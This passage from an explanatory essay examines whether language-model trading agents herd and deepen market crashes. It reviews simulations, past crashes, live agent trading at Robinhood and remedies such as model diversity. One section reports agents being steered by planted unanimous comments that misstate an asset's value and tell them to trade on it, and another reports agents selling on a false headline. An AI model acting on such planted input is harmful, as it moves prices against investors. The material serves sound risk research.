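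This can happen even if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents decides at random whether to sell 300 shares, and each dollar the price falls raises an agent's probability of selling by half a percentage point. The agents' decisions are independent given the price, but each sells an average of 1.5 more shares per dollar of decline, which makes G equal to 0.6. By contrast, agents that all misread the same report but ignore the price have perfectly correlated errors and a G of zero.

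Correlation also doesn't show which way agents trade. Two agents that both sell after a fall are as strongly correlated as two that both buy, but selling deepens the fall and buying cushions it. The correlation of about 0.48 in Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios may partly reflect a common reaction to recent price trends, since the scenarios varied those trends. But it doesn't show whether that reaction would calm or destabilise a market.

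### Do language models follow trends or correct them?

Whether shared behaviour calms or breaks a market seems to depend on what the agents can see. In market simulations, Ross and colleagues showed each agent the price and a slightly noisy estimate of fair value. The agents traded correctively, buying when the price was below the estimate and selling when it was above.

Nobody supplies such an estimate in a real market. The extrapolation from recent returns described earlier comes from *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, which gave the open model Qwen3-32B only a share's returns over the past twelve months, without the company's name or the dates, and asked for next month's return. The model's forecasts depended on all twelve months, but most on the latest. The same model also overreacted when it forecast series of random numbers, and it overreacted most when past values contained no information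 about the next one.

Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor made its extrapolation slightly worse. The table shows how much its forecast rose, in percentage points, when last month's return was ten points higher.

| Version of the model | Change in forecast |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | +3.9 |
| Told to be a rational investor | +4.3 |
| Warned about extrapolation bias | +2.3 |
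| Retrained on actual later returns | −1.2 |

After retraining, which cost a few hundred dollars, the model forecast that recent winners would do slightly worse, the reverse of its earlier pattern. If agents traded on these forecasts, a developer could turn every agent using that model from a trend follower into a contrarian with one update, or accidentally do the opposite. But the forecasts are for monthly returns, and an agent could react quite differently to a five-minute fall.

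Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, let forecasts drive the price directly. (This is a different Saxena from the one in Wang and Saxena.) They used a laboratory market designed for people, in which six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price in each period is

(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

and fair value is 60. Higher forecasts raise the price, so optimism is partly self-fulfilling. The agents know prices only up to the previous period, so they have to forecast two periods ahead. If all of them assume that the latest change will repeat in both periods, each price change causes another about 2/1.05, or 1.9, times as large. That is a gain well above 1, and the price climbs until it reaches the experiment's limit of 1,000 on forecasts.

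Saxena and colleagues ran this market with 15 models, using six copies of a single model in each run. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

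Adding a stronger model to a market of weaker ones does not necessarily stabilise it. Saxena and colleagues put a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. The stronger agent began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend, which was sensible because it was rewarded for accuracy. The Gemini agent tried to work out what the others would forecast, and bubbles in its markets formed and collapsed slightly faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious, and bubbles took longer to form.

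In another market, each of the six agents ran on a different model, and only two of those models formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. An agent's response to price therefore depends on what the other traders are doing, so testing one model in isolation can't establish G for a mixed market.

Some of the calm may also come from memorised training data. When asked, both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash recognised the experiment from its instructions, and Gemini sometimes cited the price formula, which it had not been given. Saxena and colleagues think this doesn't explain their main results, since no model reproduced the human results exactly or recalled how high the bubbles had gone. But a model that recognises the experiment may also recall the right answer, 60, more easily.

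In an earlier experiment, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two markets. Higher forecasts raised the price in the first market and lowered it in the second, as in farming, where growers who expect high prices plant too much, which pushes the price down. The agents had information about which kind of market they were in, and they followed trends in the first but generally not in the second.

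If every agent in the second market expects the last price to repeat, a price $10 above fair value is followed by one $9.50 below it, so k is about 1.95. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overshot repeatedly. GPT-3.5 took about 25 periods to settle and GPT-4 took 10 to 15, while people usually needed no more than ten. Both models are now old, but any agent that doesn't consider how others will respond to the same information could easily make the same mistake.

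### When every agent is told the value

Ross and colleagues tested how corrective trading affects a whole market. They simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. Noise traders placed random orders, and the researchers replaced more and more of them with agents that all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They ran each combination five times with different random numbers.

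Tracking error, the average distance between price and true value, fell as the number of language-model agents rose. In markets with only these agents, it was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively.

| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

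Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but this ranking fits the arithmetic of k in a deep enough market. If most of the tracking error came from the two jumps in value, these agents closed roughly 20% to 40% of the gap in each round. At that rate, more aggressive trading brings the price back sooner. In a market five times thinner, k would be around 1 or above for all three models, and the ranking would reverse because Gemini would overshoot the most. The finding that language models improve prices therefore applies to the market depth that Ross and colleagues chose.

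Shared corrective trading can also drive the price towards a false value. In another set of simulations, run three times per combination, every agent read the same eight comments in each round. The agents still kept the price close to the true value when the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. But when all eight claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the tracking error rose steeply with the number of agents, reaching five to seven times the noise-only level.

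Under the generic comments, every order moved the price towards true value, but under the misleading ones only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Sonnet did worst despite being the most capable of the three on general benchmarks. The agents' strong response to mispricing had been useful when they knew the true value, but when they were misled it moved the price quickly in the wrong direction.

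The error is larger than the false value alone would explain. If the price stayed near $100 with noise traders, it would be about $10 from true value on average, so an error five to seven times as large would be $50 to $70. Agents that moved the price to a value 30% too low would produce an error of only about $31. Either the agents sold far past the false value, or the noise traders kept the price closer to true value than this estimate assumes.

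These simulations are an extreme case. The comments were unanimous and never changed their message. They also instructed agents to trade on the lower figure, so some of the failure may have come from agents following that instruction rather than believing the figure. The market had one asset and no human investors who might have noticed a bargain. Volatility rose with the agents' share even under the generic comments, perhaps because a price that quickly follows jumps in value moves more than one that ignores them.

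### Crashes that agents deepen and crashes they start

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the asset is always worth $100, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. A steady sale of q shares per second therefore pushes the price down by about q/80 dollars, where the value traders buy everything being sold. The size of the fall depends on how fast shares are sold and only indirectly on how many.

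To imitate a crash that begins outside the agents, as in 2010, Wang and Saxena had a large trader sell 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula and the simulation without agents both gave a fall of 9.2%. They then added their 300-share agents, which decided every four minutes whether to trade, and repeated each simulation 50 times.

Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%. With twice as many it reached 17.3%, and 800 agents took it to 23.7%. The owners of the 400 agents finished 6.9% behind investors who had held their shares. Gemini's agents both bought and sold during the dip, and 400 of them deepened the fall only to 10.8%. Luna's agents again had no effect.

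Going from 9.2% to 17.3% multiplies the shock by 1.9, which corresponds to a G of about 0.47 in the earlier formula. But this value is specific to this crash. The DeepSeek agents mostly held through small falls, sold after large ones, and could sell their 300 shares only once. G was therefore low at first, rose as the price fell, and dropped to zero when they ran out of shares. A regulator who measured G on an ordinary day would probably get a value close to zero.

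Instructions can create feedback in a model that otherwise has none. Wang and Saxena gave Luna's agents five investor profiles, including a momentum trader. With 400 such agents, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 12.7%. A smaller sale lowered the price by 2.6% when all the Luna agents had the same neutral instructions, but by at least 5% in every run with the five profiles.

The next table shows how the outside crash changes with the agents' timing, the size of their orders and the other traders. The agents follow DeepSeek's measured behaviour.

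| Change to the simulation | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Agents split each sale into four orders | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
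| Market depth does not shrink in turbulence | 9.2% | 13.4% |

Faster agents do the most damage. If they decide every minute, they can sell all their shares in a quarter of the time, while the value traders buy no faster than before. This is worrying because models are becoming faster and cheaper to run. Spreading the orders out helps considerably, but the agents made the crash worse in every setting Wang and Saxena tried.

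A false headline crashes the market differently, with almost no contribution from price feedback. With 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run, whichever of the three models they used. The average fall was 9.6% with both DeepSeek and Luna, even though only DeepSeek sells on falling prices. The agents sold because of the headline, and most had no shares left by the time they could have reacted to the fall. In Ising model terms, the common field h caused this crash on its own.

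The 9.6% crash also depends on timing and order size, but mainly when there are few agents. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares over four minutes, they sell about 500 shares a second, enough to hold the price about $6 below value. The rest of the drop comes from orders that arrive in bunches by chance while market depth is shrinking. Splitting each sale into four orders smooths out the bunches. Either this or doubling the value traders' buying prevented a crash with 200 agents, whose steady selling would lower the price by only about $3. Neither change prevented one with 400. When agents made decisions at widely different intervals, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

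Each model's behaviour is based on only nine answers per market situation, but the small sample doesn't seem to matter much for DeepSeek. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, 400 agents still deepened the outside crash to between about 16% and 18%. They also ran some headline simulations in which Luna made every decision live during the ten minutes after the news, using prices that its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as with the measured probabilities.

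The value traders are a bigger uncertainty. They always know the asset is worth $100, never run out of money and never panic. Human investors who saw a 10% fall after alarming news might well wait, or sell too, and the simulation would then underestimate the crash. But professional traders who recognised a false report could buy much more aggressively than the simulated value traders do.

### A multiplier for the whole financial system

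Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to put a number on amplification in real markets. In their model, AI traders receive signals that share a common error. If this error makes them sell, the price falls below what the company is worth. The low price then damages the company itself, for instance by raising its borrowing costs, so part of the error becomes real. They calculate that the largest losses grow by a factor of

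1 / (1 − r), where r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that rely on AI, ρ measures how much error their signals share, β is the fraction of the gap between price and value that feeds back into value, and λ′ is price impact, or how far an order moves the price. The paper estimates r at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

The formula looks like the one for G, but G describes a price fall that causes more selling, while β describes a price fall that harms the company. The second process is probably much slower, so it would matter little in a crash that lasts ten minutes.

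Meng and Chen prove that when β is zero, r is zero too. Shared errors then add to price volatility, but the extra volatility doesn't feed on itself. This agrees with the earlier example of agents that misread a report but ignore the price. Shared errors can still do harm without feedback, although Meng and Chen describe a market full of similar AI traders as harmless in that case. Luna's agents crashed the simulated market after a false headline, even though there was no feedback. The proof also leaves out trend following, which can amplify losses even when β is zero.

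The role of λ′ is hard to make sense of. Price impact is the inverse of market depth, so a high λ′ means a thin market. Since λ′ is in the denominator, the formula implies that thin markets amplify shocks less, but G is larger in a thin market. The claim that risk accelerates as more institutions adopt AI depends on this term, because λ′ falls with adoption in the model. Meng and Chen describe this fall as a loss of depth, but by their own definition it is a gain in depth.

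The weakest input is the estimate of AI adoption, φ = 0.70, which is based on evidence that the portfolios of American investment managers have become more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical portfolios). This small rise doesn't show that 70% of institutions use AI. Portfolios also become more alike when money moves into index funds or when a few large technology companies make up more of everyone's holdings. During the pandemic in 2020, similarity briefly jumped to 0.131, and AI adoption can hardly have risen and fallen that quickly.

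Meng and Chen's own simulation starts with 10% of institutions using AI and ends with about 40%. If φ is 0.40 and everything else stays the same, r falls to between 0.09 and 0.20, and extreme losses are only about 10% to 25% larger. Even this range depends on β, which they estimate from how long prices stay away from analysts' estimates of value. They acknowledge that prices could also stay away because investors are still learning what a company is worth.

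Better data on AI use would improve the estimate of φ but reveal little about G. Quarterly holdings record what a fund owned on one day, and when the price drops, one of two funds with identical portfolios may buy while the other sells. To estimate G, a researcher would need to know how much each agent buys or sells in the minutes after a fall, and the market's depth at that moment.

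## What real markets have shown so far

Language-model agents are new to real markets, so most evidence about crashes comes from people and older trading programs. Past episodes can still help distinguish between explanations of why traders act alike, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Size of the fall | Warning signs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (Cont-Bouchaud) | The cluster's order divided by L | Large moves become more common as c nears 1 | None, because the share has no underlying value |
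| Strong imitation (Ising-type) | Large, with most traders on one side | Higher volatility and slower recovery from small shocks | Slow, and sometimes only after good news |
| Common input | The orders of everyone who received the input, divided by L | None before the input arrives | Soon after the input is withdrawn |
| Reaction to price | The first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − G) | Thinner markets, or more traders who must sell after losses | Once the automatic or forced selling stops |

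### August 2007: funds with the same positions

In early August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in history lost between 5% and 30% of their value. They used computer models to buy some shares and "short" others, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Combining the two was supposed to protect them from general market movements. The S&P 500 index rose on 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began.

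The funds kept their holdings secret, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day the strategy bought the shares that had done worst the day before and shorted those that had done best. It lost 6.85% between Tuesday and Thursday, although its daily returns in 2006 had typically varied by only about 0.5%. On Friday it gained 5.92%. Many funds also traded with borrowed money. With eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own, the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days.

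Khandani and Lo tentatively suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and those funds cut their own positions to limit risk. Funds that had sold by Thursday missed much of Friday's rebound, so the episode fits the definition of a correlated failure.

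Borrowing creates this kind of feedback. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions, half bought and half shorted. A 1.16% loss on one half, as on the Tuesday, costs it $4.64 million. To get back to eight dollars of positions per dollar of capital, it has to close about $37 million of positions, or eight dollars for every dollar lost.

Khandani and Lo suggest that the funds' holdings overlapped because the funds had searched the same historical data with similar methods and found the same patterns. The funds probably didn't copy one another directly, because they couldn't see one another's holdings. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk. That software is probably the closest historical counterpart to a shared base model, although it didn't make the trading decisions.

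The Cont-Bouchaud model captures part of this. A cluster can represent funds that use similar tools, and their joint orders would be very large. But the members of a cluster all trade at once, whereas these losses grew over three days as funds reacted to earlier losses. The model also doesn't explain the rebound.

The warning signs have several possible explanations. Volatility had risen in the preceding months, as we would expect if imitation were strong, but trouble in the mortgage market could also have caused that. Since 2000, such funds' returns each month had also become more closely related to their returns the month before. This might indicate slower recovery from shocks, but Khandani and Lo interpret it as a sign that the funds' holdings had become harder to sell. Friday's rebound is more informative, because prices should not have recovered most of their losses in a day if imitation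 had been strong enough to keep a majority selling.

The funds held the same positions because they had a common input, and forced selling made them lose money together. The common input alone doesn't explain the timing, since no news on 7 August gave every fund a reason to sell.

The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered extreme losses. Funds had less money in such strategies then and probably borrowed less to invest in them. By 2007, competition had cut the strategy's average daily return from 0.57% to 0.13%, and a fund needed almost nine dollars of positions per dollar of capital to match the return that two dollars of positions had earned in 1998. Similar methods seem to have become dangerous only once enough borrowed money was invested in them.

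Later work made the recovery look less complete. In a follow-up using transaction records, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2010) found that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year. They identified two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and another on the morning of 6 August. They also found signs that traders who normally absorb other people's orders began withdrawing from the market on 8 August, which would mean that market depth shrank just when the funds were trying to sell.

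### May 2010: one large seller and a market without buyers

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The two main American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

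The regulators traced the crash to the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its program was set to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next was 900. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that also depended on price and time.

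In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Intermediaries, who buy and sell throughout the day and rarely hold much for long, together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the company wanted to sell. By 2:45 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

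The 16 most active intermediaries, which the study calls high-frequency traders, didn't change their behaviour as prices collapsed. On all four days they tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell. Shortly before the low point they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. The same trading pattern had caused no crash on the three previous days, but it added to the selling once buyers had become scarce.

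There was also feedback through trading volume, which none of the herding models includes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Such trades raise volume without adding lasting buyers, and the company's program responded to rising volume by placing more sell orders.

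This crash didn't start with a herd. The Cont-Bouchaud model could treat the company as one very large cluster, but it keeps market depth, L, constant. If depth falls to a hundredth of its former level, the same order moves the price a hundred times as far under the model's linear price rule. Waiting orders aren't an exact measure of L, because new ones keep arriving, but a model with constant depth would clearly have underestimated the fall.

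The recovery helps separate the other explanations. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the drop. A common input doesn't explain the crash and recovery, because traders' day-long worries about European debt can't have disappeared in five seconds. Strong imitation would have left most traders selling after the pause. Price feedback fits better, since a pause interrupts the chain of sales and gives buyers time to return.

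The market showed warning signs before the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that sellers were struggling to find buyers before the large sale began. Thin trading and high volatility would be expected before a crash driven by price feedback, but they also occur on many days when no crash follows.

Some individual shares fell much further than the index. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Many came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. These investors could sell together without copying one another or reading the same news. The Opus agents that set their TSMC stop prices within a few dollars of each other created the same kind of risk.

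### False news in 2000 and 2013

In August 2000, a fake press release claimed that the technology company Emulex was under investigation, would restate its profits and had lost its chief executive. News services repeated it, and the shares fell by about 60%, a loss of $2.2 billion. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading, Emulex denied the story, and the shares recovered most of the loss the same day.

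The false tweet about explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press account in April 2013, had a smaller effect on a much larger market. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, as the news agency and others denied the report.

A common input explains both episodes well. Prices fell when the false report arrived and rose again after the denial. The Cont-Bouchaud model doesn't include news, so it can't link the fall to the report or the recovery to the denial. Neither episode had a warning sign, and there is no reason to expect one when the cause is a hoaxer's decision.

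The fast recoveries rule out imitation strong enough to keep a majority selling after the news has changed, but they don't rule out weaker imitation. Even at βJ = 0.9, where imitation makes recovery ten times slower, prices would recover in less than two minutes if traders reconsidered every ten seconds. Some traders and programs probably also sold because the price was falling, without having seen the report. Nobody can separate the effects of imitation and reaction to price using prices alone.

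None of the models could have predicted the size of either fall. Even with the common-input explanation, a forecaster would need to know how many traders will believe a report, how much they will sell and how many buyers will remain. That explanation does show why one company's shares could fall so much further than a whole index, since it takes far fewer orders to move them.

Both recoveries depended on someone who could say with authority that the report was false. If copies of a base model all misread a true report, a company or news agency would have nothing to deny. Other traders would have to recognise the mistake and buy, and they might do so slowly if they assumed each agent had decided to sell independently.

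These famous cases are also a biased sample. People recognise a false alarm partly because the price rebounds, so they are less likely to notice a shared mistake that takes months to correct. The speed of these recoveries is therefore weak evidence of how long shared errors usually last.

### AI agents in live markets

Robinhood began to let customers connect their own agents on 27 May 2026, at first only for trading shares. By early July, its 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, according to company figures that The Information reported. Robinhood's count had passed 150,000 by September, which would be about 0.5% of customers if each account belonged to a different customer.

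A small share of accounts can produce a large share of trading. In the E-mini market of 2010, the 16 high-frequency traders were about 0.1% of accounts, but they took part in roughly a third of the trading volume on the days before the crash. AI agents could also trade more than their share of accounts suggests, because an agent can watch prices all day and trade far more often than its owner would.

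There is no published figure for the agents' share of trading, but if the average agent account held $2,000 and traded all of it every day, the 150,000 accounts would trade $300 million a day. Investors trade hundreds of billions of dollars of American stocks on a typical day, so the agents' share would be around a tenth of a per cent or less. To match the $4.1 billion sale of May 2010, each account would have to sell about $27,000 of investments at nearly the same time.

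A single small company's stock is more vulnerable. The 200 agents that usually crashed Wang and Saxena's simulated stock together held $6 million of its shares. A tenth of Robinhood's agent accounts would own just as much if each held $400 of a stock that trades as thinly. To cause a similar crash, those agents would also need to run on models that responded to the news in the same way, but Robinhood lets customers choose their own agents, so the models may differ.

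An agent can currently use only the money its owner has deposited in its separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This makes a repeat of 2007 less likely, because it should keep agents from building up the kind of borrowing that forced hedge funds to sell. But Robinhood plans to add options and futures, which can magnify gains and losses even without a loan. It has also introduced round-the-clock share trading, according to *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Market depth is usually lower at night, so the same orders could move prices further.

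Robinhood's count leaves out agents at other brokers and investment firms, as well as people who ask a chatbot what to buy and then place the order themselves. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, argues that investors who rely on similar models will make the same mistakes together, particularly in markets where individuals do much of the trading. Alsahli also expects professional managers to profit by trading against them. If so, the professionals would limit the damage, as the value traders did in the earlier simulations, provided they recognised the mistake and moved quickly enough.

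No one has publicly documented a case of language-model agents moving a live market by trading alike. The closest evidence is from the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, in which agents made similar trades at live prices but with simulated money. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence of safety, because retail agents have been trading at Robinhood for about six months and their orders are probably too small to stand out in most shares. Public trading data also don't identify the base model behind an order. An investigator with that information could calculate the herding measure H for each model family and check whether prices reversed after that family's agents traded together.

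### What officials have warned about

Officials raised the possibility of AI herding before there was much live trading to study. In December 2025, the scientific committee advising the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system, published a report on AI. It listed features of AI models that could increase systemic risk, including their similarity, their speed and the small number of companies that supply them.

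The Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that AI agents acting on their own might set off a market collapse, as Wang and Saxena report. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI trading agents at registered brokers. They asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior".

These statements show that officials take the risk seriously, but they don't add evidence that it has materialised. The European report came out months before Robinhood's service existed, and the service was less than five weeks old at the end of June, so the warnings had to rely mainly on reasoning, past crashes and experiments. A Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena cite found that 72% of American banks had no emergency shut-off for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures. That suggests many banks would respond slowly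 to a faulty model, but it doesn't show how often their models would make the same trade.

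## Does a wider choice of models reduce the risk?

Regulators who fear that many agents will trade alike could encourage the agents' owners to use a wider range of models. This would help if the agents trade alike because of a bias in a shared model, but the other causes of similar trading require different remedies.

| Why agents trade alike | Remedy | What the remedy doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
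| They copy one another | Limit what they see of one another's trades and messages | Rules they have already copied |
| They share a model's bias | Use more varied models | Biases that most models have in common |
| They read the same report | Require a second source | Selling because the price is falling |
| They react to the same price | Stagger, vary or cap their reactions | The event that first moved the price |

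### How much variety a second model adds

Begin and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the correlation between the errors of ten copies of a small model. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Varying the sampling temperature lowered it to 0.45 but made the copies less accurate. Mixing two model families lowered it to 0.40, only slightly better than assigning roles. Ten agents from two families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.05 for ten agents with different roles.

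Larger models may differ even less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 real events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. As with forecasts of share returns, unforeseeable outcomes inflate these correlations.

Ross and colleagues found that capability predicted correlation better than a shared provider did, and they conclude that adding providers "does not address the dominant driver". Their sample of seven models is too small to establish this, since sharing a company did matter somewhat in the larger samples of Kim and colleagues. Both results suggest that a regulator should measure how models behave instead of counting the companies that sell them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language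 Models* (2026) makes the same recommendation.

Wang and Saxena tested a mixture by dividing their simulated agents equally among DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna. After the false headline, 200 mixed agents crashed the market in 92% of runs, the same rate as 200 DeepSeek agents, because all three models sell on that headline. The mixture did help when the crash began outside the agents. With 400 agents, the price fell 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. That is close to the average of the three single-model results, so the gain came from replacing some DeepSeek agents with less reactive ones. Using Luna for every agent would have reduced the fall further.

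Varying the agents' instructions did more to reduce the headline's effect. When 200 DeepSeek agents were split among five investor profiles, including a long-term saver and a value investor who held their shares, they crashed the market in only 4% of runs. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run.

### A market where the number of providers makes no difference

Saurabh Kohli simulated AI agents that manage savings for ordinary clients and found that adding model providers did not reduce market-wide selling. The simulated market contains 20 large American companies. Its underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real trading between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days to preserve calm and turbulent periods.

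Each agent forms a view of every share. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in views comes from the client's circumstances and the rest from the model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers, a figure taken from Ross and colleagues. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, and the sum of squared market shares was 0.66. The correlation between two agents' views is therefore

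0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

which makes any number of agents equivalent to 1/0.49, or about 2.0, independent deciders. With a huge number of equally small providers, the 0.66 would fall to zero and the number of deciders would rise only to 3.5.

The agents also follow automatic risk rules. Half of them reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile than a set target, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. They check these rules daily and trade immediately. Clients consult their agents more often after large price moves, which leads to more trading.

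Kohli measures tail loss as the five-day price fall, caused by the agents alone, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents held 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. It hardly changed when Kohli varied the concentration of providers. The next table shows how other changes affected it when agents held 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
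| Ten equally popular providers | +0.2% |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | +6% |
| Large random variations added to agents' views | +12% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The limit on trading, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, takes effect when agents' orders reach 20% of a day's normal volume and then caps them at 10%. It was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because the agents then seldom all tried to sell at once.

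The best way to reduce the tail loss depends on which rule the agents follow. Varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65% when every agent had a volatility target, but had no clear effect when every agent had a loss rule. Spreading orders out worked better for loss rules, cutting the tail loss by 34%. Speed also matters, since agents with the same views and rules caused 1.5 to 1.9 times the tail loss of an older type of automated adviser that reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates.

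### Crowding into one share and selling the whole market

The number of providers has no effect here because the agents' views mostly move money between shares. An agent that favours one company buys its shares and sells another's. If many agents share that view, they distort the company's price relative to others, but the market as a whole barely moves. A risk rule instead makes an agent sell a little of everything, so when thousands of agents follow the same rule on the same day, the whole market falls.

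Kohli separated the two effects by making the agents act more strongly on their views. Price distortions between shares rose from 327 to 445 basis points, while the market-wide tail loss stayed about the same. Kohli concludes that varied models help against crowding, but the effect in the simulation was small. When agents held strong views, ten equal providers reduced the distortions by 5%, give or take three percentage points, while tailored advice reduced them by 15%.

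The number of providers mattered much more when only one provider's model had an error. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic about shares in general for five days. The market fell by 105 basis points when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 19 basis points when it served 10%. When every provider had the same error, the market fell by about 125 basis points regardless of how the agents were divided among providers.

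Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, they deepened the crash by 8.58 percentage points, from 39.7% to about 48%. The three remedies together reduced the extra fall to 2.52 points, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market's lowest point was slightly higher than it would have been without them. The 10% share is a future scenario, since Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would need tens of millions of dollars each to hold that much of the American stock market today.

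Kohli's assumptions produce part of the main result. The simulated agents are not language models, and they follow the same risk rules whichever provider they use, so changing providers cannot change how they respond to a falling market. Real models do differ in their responses. DeepSeek sold after large falls, while Luna did not. If agents let the model decide when to sell instead of following a fixed rule, the choice of model would affect market-wide selling.

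The large benefit of varying the rules also depends on how similar the rules were at the start. Kohli gave agents with the same mix of shares and cash the same volatility target. If competing apps already use different targets, varying them further would help less. Finally, the simulation moves in one-day steps and includes only large companies, so it provides little evidence about a ten-minute crash in a thinly traded share.

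### Whether the case for model diversity conflicts with this

Nagaraj and Lee appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that regulators must limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. But they are concerned with a fault in the model itself, and in Kohli's simulation, too, such a fault does less damage when the provider is smaller. Their strictest result also assumes that nobody can intercept the harmful action, so it doesn't cover every trading error, since a broker can hold back a sell order before it reaches the market.

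The best-known theoretical argument for diversity does not depend on any model being faulty. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

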